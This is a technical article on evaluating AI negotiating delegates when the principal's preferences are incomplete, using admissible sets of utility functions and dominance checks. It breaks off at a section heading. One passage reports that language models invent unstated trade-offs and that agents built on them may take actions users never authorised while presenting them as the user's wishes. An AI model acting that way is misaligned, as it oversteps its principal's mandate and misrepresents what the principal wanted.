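# Scoring AI delegates when the principal's preferences are only partly known

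## An AI delegate, its principal and the score

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates for a person or organisation, called the principal, and may conclude a deal on the principal's behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several that companies already sell: Pine AI's agent disputes bills and cancels subscriptions over the phone, Google's "Ask for Me" rings small businesses about prices and availability, and 11x.ai's agents make outbound sales for sales representatives. The other party often wants something the principal does not, and the principal is not present to object.

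Anyone who builds or buys a delegate needs a way to tell whether it did well. A better test than how often it closes deals is to compare the deal it reached with the deals it could have reached, based on what the principal wants, since a delegate that accepts every first offer closes every time. This comparison requires a written account of the principal's preferences. Researchers who design benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) usually invent a principal whose preferences are complete. Real principals state a few preferences and leave the rest open, so the same deal can look excellent or mediocre depending on how the evaluator fills the gaps.

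### Deals, issues and utility functions

A negotiation covers one or more issues, which are the points the parties have to settle, such as price, delivery date or warranty. A deal sets a value for every issue. A utility function assigns a number to each deal, with higher numbers for deals the principal likes better.

The usual form in automated negotiation is additive. Each deal $x$ gets a score $s_i(x)$ on each issue $i$, each issue gets a weight $w_i$, and the utility is the weighted sum:

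$$u(x) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(x), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The weight on an issue is the share of the total that the principal would gain if that issue went from the bottom of its scale to the top and nothing else changed. The additive form assumes that a gain on one issue is worth the same whatever happens on the others, so it does not fit someone who minds a tight deadline only when the pay is bad. Researchers mostly accept this assumption because it keeps the arithmetic simple. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had language models negotiate a car purchase with ten terms. They gave each side a private weighted sum with randomly drawn weights, rescaled so that 0 is the value of walking away and 1 the value of the ideal contract. A yearly contest between negotiating programs also still uses the additive form for the parts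 of a larger negotiation, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026).

Ranking two deals takes a few multiplications once the issue scores and weights are known, but getting the weights from a person is much harder.

### Scoring with one known value function

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, is a clear example of a score based on a single known function. It has two tasks. In the first, an assistant agent manages a user's calendar for a day and responds to a meeting request from another person's agent. The assistant starts with a value function that rates every time slot from 0 to 1 for the user. The designers assume that the user supplied this function or somebody inferred it from past calendars. The other agent has the inverse function, so the user's best slots are its worst. At least three slots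 are free on both calendars and differ in value to the user, and the first request always conflicts with an existing entry in the user's calendar.

In the second task, an agent buying for the user haggles with a seller's agent over the price of one product. The user has a reservation price, the most they would pay, and a deal is worth the difference between that price and the agreed price. The seller has a lower reservation price, but its opening price is always above the user's reservation price.

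In both tasks the researchers know exactly which deals the two sides could plausibly accept. Negotiation theorists call this set the zone of possible agreement. For scoring purposes it supplies the feasible deals, the ones the delegate could have reached. The main score, Outcome Optimality, places the actual deal on a line between two ends of that zone: 1 for the outcome best for the user, 0 for the outcome best for the counterparty. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, an August follow-up from Microsoft, write the two versions out as formulas. For a purchase at price $p$, with buyer's reservation price $p_b$ and seller's reservation price $p_s$, and for a meeting in slot $t$ with value $v(t)$ to the user, they are

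$$\frac{p_b - p}{p_b - p_s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{v(t) - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}},$$

where $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the user's values for the best and worst slots that both sides have free. If a buyer would pay up to 100 dollars and a seller would take 60, a sale at 90 scores 0.25.

Microsoft Research ran four models as delegates: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The counterparty was always Gemini 3 Flash, and a negotiation could last at most ten rounds. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but in the marketplace task every model scored at or near 0, meaning the seller got almost all of the surplus. Scores in the calendar task were higher but still averaged below the midpoint. A prompt telling the delegate to consult every source and push for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace,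 but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

A delegate can also get a good deal by luck, if the other side opens with one, so a second score, Due Diligence, rates the process. It is the share of the delegate's choices that match those of a fixed "reasonable agent" policy, which gathers context first, opens with a position that favours the user and concedes only after better options have run out. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* combines the two scores by splitting each into high and low at 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash was high on both in 90% of calendar tasks and GPT-4.1 in 63%. In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 was low on both in 95% of tasks, while the other three models scored high on Due Diligence but still got poor prices in roughly 90%. The calendar figures are a little hard to reconcile with an average below the midpoint. A model with 90% of its outcomes at 0.5 or above has a mean of at least 0.45,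 so either most of those good outcomes were barely good or the two findings come from different prompts. Due Diligence also needs a value function, because nobody can check whether a delegate opened with a position that favours the user without knowing which positions do.

The May marketplace scores are already out of date. In August, Hua and colleagues reported scores for GPT-5.5 of 0.985 in the marketplace and 0.702 in the calendar task. They had adapted both tasks and used other opponents, which made a large difference. GPT-4.1, which had scored near 0 in the May marketplace, scored 0.804. The same model can apparently score near either end of the scale on the same kind of task, so such a score describes a delegate in a particular set-up. The August work also used the score as a training reward, which raised a small model with four billion parameters from 0.174 to 0.838 in the marketplace.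 With this kind of training, a mistake in the value function would affect the delegate's behaviour as well as its score, because training would push the delegate towards whatever the mistaken function rewards.

Getting the value function right matters more in the calendar task than in the marketplace. In the marketplace, price is the only issue and every buyer prefers to pay less, so any sensible value function ranks the deals in the same order. In the calendar task, the ranking depends entirely on the function, and a user who likes mornings and one who likes afternoons would give the same meeting opposite scores. Contracts with several issues are like the calendar task in this way.

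Other benchmarks specify their principals just as fully. The AgenticPay benchmark in *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives every buyer and seller a complete additive utility function, in money, over price and terms such as lease length or return policy. The best of five models scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards large and evenly split gains. Li and Shi's PrincipalBench has no utility function, but each briefing lists the private facts, limits and stated positions that the delegate must protect, so a judge can mark leaks and concessions against the list. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) argues that agreement rates and surplus leave out most of what an agent owes its principal. Its 1,764 scenarios pair a simulated principal and an evolving mandate with a scripted counterparty.

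Microsoft Research accepts that Outcome Optimality suits settings with clear boundaries, and that many tasks, such as drafting a sensitive message, may lack them. Even when the boundaries are clear, an evaluator who knows every feasible deal in detail may not know how the principal would rank the deals.

### The delegate's ignorance and the evaluator's

Some researchers, including the organisers of the 2019 ANAC contest, have dropped the assumption that the delegate knows its principal's preferences. In earlier years, each competing program received its full utility function. In *CFP*, the call for entries, Baarslag (2019) announced that programs would get only a ranking of some possible agreements, from worst to best. The organisers took existing scenarios, each with a full additive utility function $u$, and randomly generated rankings of different lengths from $u$. A shorter ranking gave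 a program less information. The programs then traded offers for up to 1,000 rounds. A program that agreed to outcome $\omega^*$ scored $u(\omega^*)$, the outcome's value under the function the program had not been given.

Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*, confirm that the organisers ran and scored the contest in this way. The winner among the 21 programs, AgentGG, averaged 0.76, and the last-placed program averaged 0.32. Aydoğan and colleagues take the top programs' performance as a sign that a program can recover enough of the true utility function from a partial ranking. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* (2021) describes the next year's league, which gave programs less information and let them question the user, but penalised them for doing so.

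"True utility function" is a fair phrase in that contest, because the organisers started with the function and derived the partial ranking from it. If two programs have the same ranking and settle on different outcomes that it does not compare, the contest rightly scores one above the other, because the organisers know the utility of each outcome. The contest therefore measures how well a program guesses a fact that the evaluator already has.

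*AcCoRD* (2026) similarly tests language-model agents with simulated users who may withhold a preference, hold it flexibly, or not yet have formed it when the conversation starts. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. These simulated users are closer to how people behave than a ranking is, but the designers still control which preferences each scenario contains, so the evaluator knows preferences that the agent doesn't.

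With real principals, the evaluator doesn't fully know their preferences either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company set up a small classified market among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. The delegates then bargained with one another without checking back. In the run that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and people handed over the actual goods. One participant got the same model of snowboard he already owned, and his interview had not settled whether he would want a second one. Anthropic presents the purchase as a sign of how uncannily well the delegate had read his tastes, though it grants that a person would probably not have bought a duplicate.

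Anthropic ran three further copies of the market for study. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting either the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger model got better prices. On average, it sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Anthropic then asked participants to rank what they had bought and sold in the different runs. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker in the other, 17 ranked the stronger model's run higher and 11 the weaker's.

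Chance could easily produce that split (p = 0.345); passing the usual 5% threshold would have taken 20 of the 28. Anthropic's reading, that people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not notice, may well be right. The sample is also small enough to have missed a real preference for the stronger model. Or some of these people may not have cared much about the three dollars. One participant told the interviewer that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". If his delegate sold a lamp a little cheaply, it did not obviously serve him worse. Prices measure how well a delegate did only if price is what its principal cared about, and Anthropic did not have the 69 utility functions needed to check that.

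An evaluator can know the principal's preferences in full while the delegate has to guess them, as in ANAC, and a delegate that guesses better will then score better. When the evaluator has only what the principal said, it may be impossible to tell which delegate guesses better, because a short ranking or a ten-minute interview fits many utility functions and the evaluator has no grounds for preferring one of them.

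### An illustrator's contract

For example, an illustrator sends a delegate to negotiate a contract with a publisher on three issues: the fee, the schedule, and the rights she keeps in her own work. Each issue is scored from 0 to 100, and higher scores are better for her. Her utility is a weighted sum of these scores, which are not in dispute. She has said only one thing about the weights, which is that the fee matters to her at least as much as the schedule, and the schedule at least as much as the rights ($w_{\text{fee}} \ge w_{\text{schedule}} \ge w_{\text{rights}}$). The delegate can reach five contracts.

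The last two columns of the table give each contract's utility under two weightings of fee, schedule and rights, in that order. Both weightings are consistent with everything she has said.

| Contract | Fee | Schedule | Rights kept | Utility at 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Utility at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| B | 50 | 100 | 90 | 64.0 | 73.0 |
| C | 67 | 61 | 58 | 64.9 | 63.4 |
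| D | 64 | 52 | 64 | 61.6 | 60.4 |
| E | 40 | 50 | 30 | 41.0 | 41.0 |

Under the first weighting A is the best contract of the five and beats B by 8 points. Under the second, B is the best and beats A by 13. The reason is easy to see issue by issue. Compared with B, contract A brings 40 more points on the fee and costs 70 on the schedule and 60 on the rights. A is therefore better exactly when

$$40\,w_{\text{fee}} > 70\,w_{\text{schedule}} + 60\,w_{\text{rights}},$$

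and her two comparisons do not settle whether that holds.

Suppose the delegate signs A, and an evaluator applies the calendar formula with the principal's worst feasible contract as 0 and her best as 1. The delegate scores 1.00 with the first weighting and (60 − 41) / (73 − 41), or 0.59, with the second. A delegate that signed B would score 0.74 with the first weighting and 1.00 with the second. Which delegate served her better therefore depends on the weighting, which was the evaluator's choice and not hers.

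Choosing weights in the middle does not help much, because a small change in them can reverse the result. At 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, B wins by 68.5 to 66. At 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, A's fee advantage is worth 26 points and its losses 23, so A wins. Neither result adds any information about the illustrator beyond what she said at the start, even though the scores look precise.

Asking her for exact weights may not give the evaluator reliable ones. Someone who is sure that the fee matters more than the schedule may have no idea whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 or 0.7 and 0.2, and if pressed she may make up a number just to end the conversation. It seems better to start with what she did say, keep every weighting that agrees with it, and see how the five contracts fare under all of them. What can an evaluator who knows only the five contracts and her two comparisons rightly conclude about a delegate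 that signed A, B or C?

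## Turning preference statements into a set of utility functions

The illustrator's two comparisons are preference statements, and each one rules out some utility functions. A utility function is admissible if it has the form the evaluator has assumed (for now, a weighted sum with known issue scores) and agrees with everything the illustrator has said. The admissible set contains all such functions. People describe what they want in ordinary sentences, so the evaluator has to translate these into inequalities to build the set.

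### From sentences to inequalities

*Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004), a survey of methods for incomplete preferences, lists five kinds of statement about weights. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 1999) uses comparisons of two whole outcomes instead. The table puts all six kinds in the illustrator's terms. She has made only the kind of statement in the top row.

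| Kind of statement | Example | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of weights | The fee matters at least as much as the schedule | $w_{\text{fee}} \ge w_{\text{schedule}}$ |
| Ranking with a margin | The fee's weight is at least 0.2 above the schedule's | $w_{\text{fee}} - w_{\text{schedule}} \ge 0.2$ |
| Ratio bound | The fee matters at least twice as much as the schedule | $w_{\text{fee}} \ge 2\,w_{\text{schedule}}$ |
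| Interval | The fee counts for 40 to 60% of the total | $0.4 \le w_{\text{fee}} \le 0.6$ |
| Ranking of differences | Fee and schedule are at least as far apart as schedule and rights | $w_{\text{fee}} - w_{\text{schedule}} \ge w_{\text{schedule}} - w_{\text{rights}}$ |
| Comparison of whole deals | I would take deal $x$ over deal $y$ | $\sum_i w_i\,(s_i(x) - s_i(y)) \ge 0$ |

Whole deals are often easier to talk about than weights. As Ha and Haddawy point out, most people can say which of two films they preferred, but few could rank costume designers. Suppose the illustrator once turned down a contract scoring 80, 40 and 40 on fee, schedule and rights and took one scoring 60, 70 and 50. Subtracting the scores issue by issue gives

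$$-20\,w_{\text{fee}} + 30\,w_{\text{schedule}} + 10\,w_{\text{rights}} \ge 0.$$

The weighting 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 passes this test by 1 point, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 fails it by 7. These two weightings led to opposite verdicts on contracts A and B, and a single remembered choice would have eliminated one of them. She has made no such choice, so both stay admissible.

Comparing deals also avoids a problem with the other five rows. A weight covers an issue's whole scale, so it depends on where the scale starts and ends. If the fee scale runs from 2,000 to 6,000 dollars, ranking the fee first means that this 4,000-dollar difference matters more to the principal than going from worst to best on any other issue. If the evaluator narrows the scale to 3,000 to 5,000 dollars, the fee's weight should halve relative to the others, although her preferences have not changed. A principal who says that money matters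 most to her is probably not thinking of either scale.

Some natural statements cannot be written as a single list of linear inequalities. Salo and Hämäläinen mention the example "the most important attribute is either cost or quality". If the illustrator said that either the fee or the schedule mattered most, the weightings (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.5, 0.45) would both be admissible. The weighting halfway between them, (0.275, 0.275, 0.45), would not be, because it gives the rights the most weight. An evaluator can split the set into two parts, one where the fee matters most and one where the schedule does, and check both.

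### The polyhedron and its corners

Since the three weights add up to 1, the possible weightings form a triangle, and at each corner one issue has all the weight. Each linear inequality cuts the triangle along a straight line and keeps one side. The remaining region has flat sides and is called a polyhedron, whatever the number of issues. The illustrator's two comparisons leave a smaller triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). At these corners she cares only about the fee, equally about fee and schedule, and equally about all three issues, respectively.

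Every admissible weighting is a mixture of the three corners:

$$w = (w_{\text{fee}} - w_{\text{schedule}})\,(1,0,0) + 2(w_{\text{schedule}} - w_{\text{rights}})\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0) + 3\,w_{\text{rights}}\,(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13).$$

The three multipliers add up to 1, and her two comparisons ensure that none of them is negative. The utility difference between two deals is linear in the weights, so at any weighting it is the same mixture of the differences at the corners. For A minus B, these differences are 40, −15 and −30. The weighting 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 mixes the corners in proportions 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 20 − 3 − 9 = 8, the same lead for A as before. If a difference has the same sign at every corner, it has that sign at every weighting her comparisons allow, so three subtractions are enough to check them all. A minus B is positive at one corner and negative at the other two,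 which is why her statements did not determine which deal she prefers.

Ha and Haddawy turn this into an algorithm that finds the corners, checks the sign at each and reports a preference for one option, for the other, or no conclusion. With many issues, there may be too many corners to list. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as judges of other models' answers, instead solves two linear programs, standard calculations that find the lowest and highest value of a linear quantity under linear inequalities. If the lowest possible difference between the options is above zero, one option is better under every admissible weighting. Researchers also still build such sets by asking questions. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) starts with a polyhedron of possible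 parameters and uses pairwise comparisons to learn where the true ones lie.

At two of the illustrator's corners, the weight on her rights is zero. Pan and colleagues warn that zero weights can hide a real advantage, and two contracts that differed only in the rights would score the same at both corners. An evaluator who is sure that the illustrator cares at least a little about the rights could add a floor such as $w_{\text{rights}} \ge 0.05$. But the floor is another preference statement, so it should come from her.

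### What the representation theorems license

Economists and statisticians start with a person who ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked, and ask when a set of utility functions can describe that ranking exactly. The options are usually lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, rebuilt expected utility theory without assuming that a person can compare any two options. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, explain that Aumann looked for a single function that gives the higher number to whichever option the person prefers. Such a function does not fully describe an incomplete ranking, because it also ranks pairs the person left open. For example, the weighting 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 is consistent with both of the illustrator's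 statements, but it ranks B above A, and she has taken no position on that pair. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ranking, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The illustrator's ranking meets the first condition because the three corner functions define it.

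A set of utility functions can fully describe an incomplete ranking, with $x$ at least as good as $y$ exactly when every function in the set gives $x$ at least as high a number. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that such a set exists under fairly familiar conditions. The prizes must form a compact space, as any finite list of contracts does. The person's preferences must be transitive, meaning that if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $y$ as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$. They must satisfy independence, meaning that someone who prefers $x$ to $y$ also prefers a coin flip between $x$ and $z$ to a coin flip between $y$ and $z$. They must also be continuous, meaning that if a preference holds all along a sequence of ever closer options, it cannot reverse at the limit. McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker continuity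 condition is enough when there are finitely many prizes, but that under this condition such a set may not exist when there are infinitely many.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, study a person who may also be unsure how likely events are, and whose options pay out different lotteries depending on, say, who wins an election. They assume that strict preference is transitive, nobody prefers an option to itself, and independence holds. They weaken the usual continuity axiom because an incomplete ranking can easily break it. For example, someone might rank a middling prize between the worst and best prizes, yet be unable to compare it with any gamble between those two. From these axioms they obtain a set of utilities. Adding two further axioms gives a set of pairs, each combining a probability with a (nearly) state-independent utility.

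Such a set can have gaps, meaning that two members fit the stated preferences but the compromises between them do not. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two people with different beliefs and different values who agree on the order of at least one pair of prizes, and keep only the strict preferences they share. Only the two people's own pairs of probability and utility functions fit those preferences. The illustrator's triangle has no such gaps because her contracts involve no uncertain events, but in other cases, filling in everything between two known positions can add pairs that do not fit.

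These theorems support using a set of utility functions when a person's preferences are orderly but incomplete. They do not show that the preferences are additive or that a few statements capture the whole ranking. They also leave open whether a gap in the ranking is in the principal's preferences or in the evaluator's knowledge of them. Different sets of functions can represent the same ranking. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique in a certain sense, but by McCarthy and colleagues' version of that result, mixing functions, rescaling them or adding constants leaves the ranking unchanged. Multiplying one of the illustrator's functions by ten would change no comparison, but it would make every gain and loss under that function ten times as large. Any score that adds up or compares amounts across functions therefore depends on a convention, which here is that weights add up to 1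 and issue scores run from 0 to 100.

### Choosing the form of the function

The evaluator assumed the weighted sum, and the illustrator never agreed to it. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007), a person's utility is additive exactly when they are indifferent between any two lotteries that offer the same chances on each issue taken separately.

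An evaluator could use two coin flips to test whether an additive utility function fits the illustrator's preferences. The first flip gives her either a contract that is good on both fee and schedule or one that is bad on both. The second gives her either a contract that is good only on the fee or one that is good only on the schedule. Both flips give her an even chance of a good fee and an even chance of a good schedule, so an additive function must rate them equally. If she minds a tight deadline only when the pay is bad, she will choose the second flip, because it never combines the two, and no weights can reproduce that choice.

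Braziunas and Boutilier use a generalised additive form, which puts interacting issues in the same group. For the illustrator it might be

$$u(x) = u_1(\text{fee}, \text{schedule}) + u_2(\text{rights}).$$

Allowing issues to interact adds unknowns. With five levels on each issue, separate curves for fee and schedule need ten numbers, while a joint table needs 25. The arithmetic also gets harder because Braziunas and Boutilier multiply unknown weights by unknown values within each group. Once a statement involves several groups, finding the largest possible utility difference generally becomes a quadratic problem, which can't be solved by checking only the corners of a polyhedron. Ha and Haddawy allow interactions among all the issues, which takes $2^n - 1$ constants for $n$ issues, or 7 for three issues and 1,023 for ten. They suspect that analysts often assume a simpler form even when the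 evidence is against it.

Another way to allow more utility functions is to keep the additive form but leave the curve for each issue unknown. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, published in 2025, builds each curve from straight pieces and treats the rise along each piece as an unknown. Utility is linear in these unknowns, so each answer still cuts a polyhedron. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, an earlier paper, uses no fixed formula and admits every utility function that meets conditions such as risk aversion and agrees with stated choices between lotteries.

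The shape of an issue's value curve can matter as much as its weight. The illustrator's issue scores are not in dispute, but suppose the fee scores measured only money, and the lower half of the fee scale was worth three times as much to her as the upper half. With the weights fixed at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A's fee advantage over B would shrink from 28 points to 14. A would still lose 20 points to B on the other two issues, so B would win by 6 points instead of A winning by 8.

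The scores must also be the principal's own. Pan and colleagues used human ratings to compare pairs of answers, and picked a winner only when one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When they used each rater's own scores for the criteria, 0.6% of the verdicts contradicted that rater's overall preference. When they used the average scores of other raters on the same 2,707 comparisons, 28.8% did. A delegate's developer who fills in typical issue scores for a principal could go wrong to a similar degree, even with correct weights.

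If the form is too narrow, the set may exclude the principal's real preferences, and she may still reject a result that holds at every corner. If it is too wide, her statements rule out little and fewer deals can be ranked. It seems reasonable to start with the additive form, ask the principal a question like the coin flips early on, and add interactions only where her answers require them.

### Contradictory and mistaken statements

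Suppose the illustrator adds that, with the fee at 90, she would clearly rather have 40 on schedule and 70 on rights than the reverse. This gives $w_{\text{rights}} > w_{\text{schedule}}$, which contradicts her earlier ranking, so no weighting satisfies both statements and the admissible set is empty. She may have misspoken. Or the schedule may stop bothering her once the pay is good, in which case both statements are true and the additive form is wrong. From an empty set, the evaluator can infer only that the statements and the form cannot all be right.

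The obvious repair is to ask her to change or withdraw statements until some weighting fits, but Salo and Hämäläinen object that she may be unwilling to go back over her answers and that withdrawing one casts doubt on the others. A program can find the smallest set of statements to remove, but that set may include the one she feels surest about. Ha and Haddawy describe the choice of which statement to drop as an open question. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version of this question. The model should act when one action is acceptable under all admissible preferences, ask when no single action is, and propose the smallest permitted change when the request cannot be met at all. In these tests, models could choose correctly among the three and still produce an unusable action, question or repair.

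Salo and Hämäläinen's alternative is to warn the principal before a conflict arises. Before each new question, the program shows her the range of answers consistent with what she has already said. If the illustrator had seen that her ranking already implied an answer about schedule and rights, she might have noticed the problem while she still remembered what she meant. This takes more computation, and if she insists on an answer outside the range, somebody still has to decide which of her statements to change. Such conflicts are more common when her statements are narrow, though narrow statements also settle more comparisons.

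Errors that cause no contradiction are harder to catch. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) recounts an experiment on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for 750,000 dollars a year and a partial one for 250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 people to choose, 48% chose the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. The two questions should yield the same inequality. An evaluator who asks only one of them gets a non-empty set of utility functions either way, but for many people it may be the wrong set.

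One remedy is to allow each statement some error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the inequality from the illustrator's imagined past choice would have −5 on the right-hand side instead of 0. Combined with her ranking, the strict inequality caps the fee's weight at 0.6, and the tolerant one caps it at 0.7. A larger tolerance makes it less likely that a mistake in one statement excludes her real preferences, but it also leaves more comparisons undecided, and the evaluator cannot determine the right tolerance from her statements.

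### Misreadings by people and by language models

A listener can write down the wrong inequality even when the principal is clear. Two experiments in 2015 and 2016 on Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, measured how often human agents do this. Students from eight countries negotiated a contract between a musician and a broadcasting company. Those acting for the musician read a description of his priorities, with circles showing their relative importance in one experiment and bars in the other. They then divided 100 points among four issues and scored the options within each. In each experiment, only about 22% of them got every ranking right. Even for the ranking of the issues, the simplest kind of statement in the table above, only 34.5% of those shown circles and 28% of those shown bars got the full order right.

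The task was awkward because two issues were equally important and the scoring form listed the last two in a different order from the description. Agents with more accurate scores also judged the course of the bargaining better. Valued by the musician's own preferences, the final contracts mostly did not differ significantly between more and less accurate agents, perhaps because the other side also shapes the contract. When an evaluator works from a misread ranking, however, the error directly affects the score.

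Language models have a related tendency to assume trade-offs that nobody stated. Pan and colleagues told six open-weight models, run without extended reasoning, exactly which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. They instructed the models to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better on some criterion, and explicitly banned majority voting. All six models got every clear case right, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, depending on the model. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the labels, that answer was better on more criteria. Contract B is better than A on two of the three issues, so a model with this tendency would prefer B.

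With reasoning on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Reasoning helped less when the models had to read the answers themselves and the instructions left the trade-offs open. In that setting, GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, also from 2026, reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases where they do not. An agent built on such a model may do things the user never authorised and present them as the user's wishes.

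It may help to give the language model a smaller task. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, from April 2026, uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a party's preferences from both its statements and its offers. On one of two accuracy measures, this consistently did better than using offers alone or having a language model guess the preferences directly. The method assumes that the speaker is sincere, and it estimates an opponent's preferences. A principal, unlike an opponent, is normally willing to check the result. A model could therefore turn the illustrator's remarks into inequalities, and the evaluator could test a few of their consequences by asking her to choose between contracts before using the inequalities for scoring.

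## Dominance checks across the whole set

Some comparisons come out the same under every weighting that the illustrator's statements allow. To find them, an evaluator takes two feasible deals $x$ and $y$ and looks for the admissible weighting that is least favourable to $x$:

$$d(x,y) = \min_{w \in W} \; \sum_i w_i\,(s_i(x) - s_i(y)),$$

where $W$ is the set of admissible weightings. If $d(x,y)$ is at least zero, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ throughout the set. If the largest value of the same difference is also above zero, $x$ is strictly better somewhere and therefore dominates $y$. If the smallest and largest values are both zero, the deals tie everywhere and neither dominates.

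Each calculation is a linear program. Checking the corners is again enough, so the evaluator needs only the five contracts' utilities at the illustrator's three corners.

| Contract | Fee only | Fee and schedule equally | All three equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 80 |
| C | 67 | 64 | 62 |
| D | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| E | 40 | 45 | 40 |

C is ahead of D by 3, 6 and 2 points, so it dominates D. All four other contracts dominate E. That settles five of the ten pairs. In each of the other five, each contract leads in at least one column, so neither dominates. A, B and C are therefore undominated, and D would be too if C were not in the set.

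Two of the five verdicts depend on what the illustrator said. If she had said nothing, each corner would put all the weight on a single issue, so a contract would have to match or beat another on every issue to dominate it. B, C and D would still dominate E. But A is worse than E on the schedule, and C is worse than D on the rights, so those two pairs would be undecided.

### Necessary and possible preference

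Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, built a ranking method on the same calculation. They call $x$ necessarily preferred to $y$ if it is at least as good under all the utility functions that fit the person's statements, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. Their set of utility functions is larger than the illustrator's triangle. The person compares a few whole options, and each issue may have any value curve that never falls as the issue improves. This work grew into a research programme called robust ordinal regression.

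When the person has made no statements, the necessary relation is just issue-by-issue dominance, as in the illustrator's case. Greco and colleagues point out that each further comparison adds at least one pair to the necessary relation and removes at least one from the possible relation, unless dominance already implied that comparison. The difference between the two relations therefore shrinks as the person says more.

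Possible preference, unlike necessary preference, need not be transitive, and an evaluator could easily miss this. D may be better than A, because it leads by 10 points when all three issues count equally. A may be better than C, because it leads by 23 when only the fee counts. Yet D cannot be better than C. A delegate's developer who defends D against C by comparing each with A is using two different weightings in one argument.

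Comparing ranges is another shortcut, but it can miss dominated options. Over the whole triangle, C's utility runs from 62 to 67 and D's from 58 to 64. These ranges overlap even though C dominates D, because D only reaches 64 at the weighting where C reaches 67. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, recommends ranges as a quick first screen. Ranges take two calculations per option, while checking every pair takes $n^2 - n$ for $n$ options. With 100 feasible deals, that is 200 calculations against 9,900. For the illustrator, the screen removes E, whose best utility of 45 is below every other contract's worst, but it doesn't remove D.

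All this assumes the issue scores are right. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (Corrente, Greco and Słowiński, 2012) replaces each score with an interval. In its strictest version, $x$ has to beat $y$ even when all of $x$'s scores are at the bottom of their intervals and all of $y$'s are at the top.

Suppose each of the illustrator's issue scores could be 2 points too high or too low. Every lead in the table could then shrink by 4 points. The verdicts against E would still hold, since the smallest lead over it is 10 points, but C's lead over D could disappear, because it is only 3 points at one corner and 2 at another.

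A principal may want to know why an evaluator calls a deal worse, and a minimum over a polyhedron will not convince many people. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, break the verdict into a chain of simple steps, each of which holds under every admissible function. Comparing C with D takes two steps. First, moving 6 points from the rights to the schedule changes D from 64, 52 and 64 to 64, 58 and 58. The result is at least as good for the illustrator, because she said the schedule matters at least as much as the rights. Second, C offers 3 more points than this result on both the fee and the schedule, with the same rights. In general these chains can be arbitrarily long, though they show that the length is bounded when the person's statements use only two levels per issue.

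### Undominated but never best

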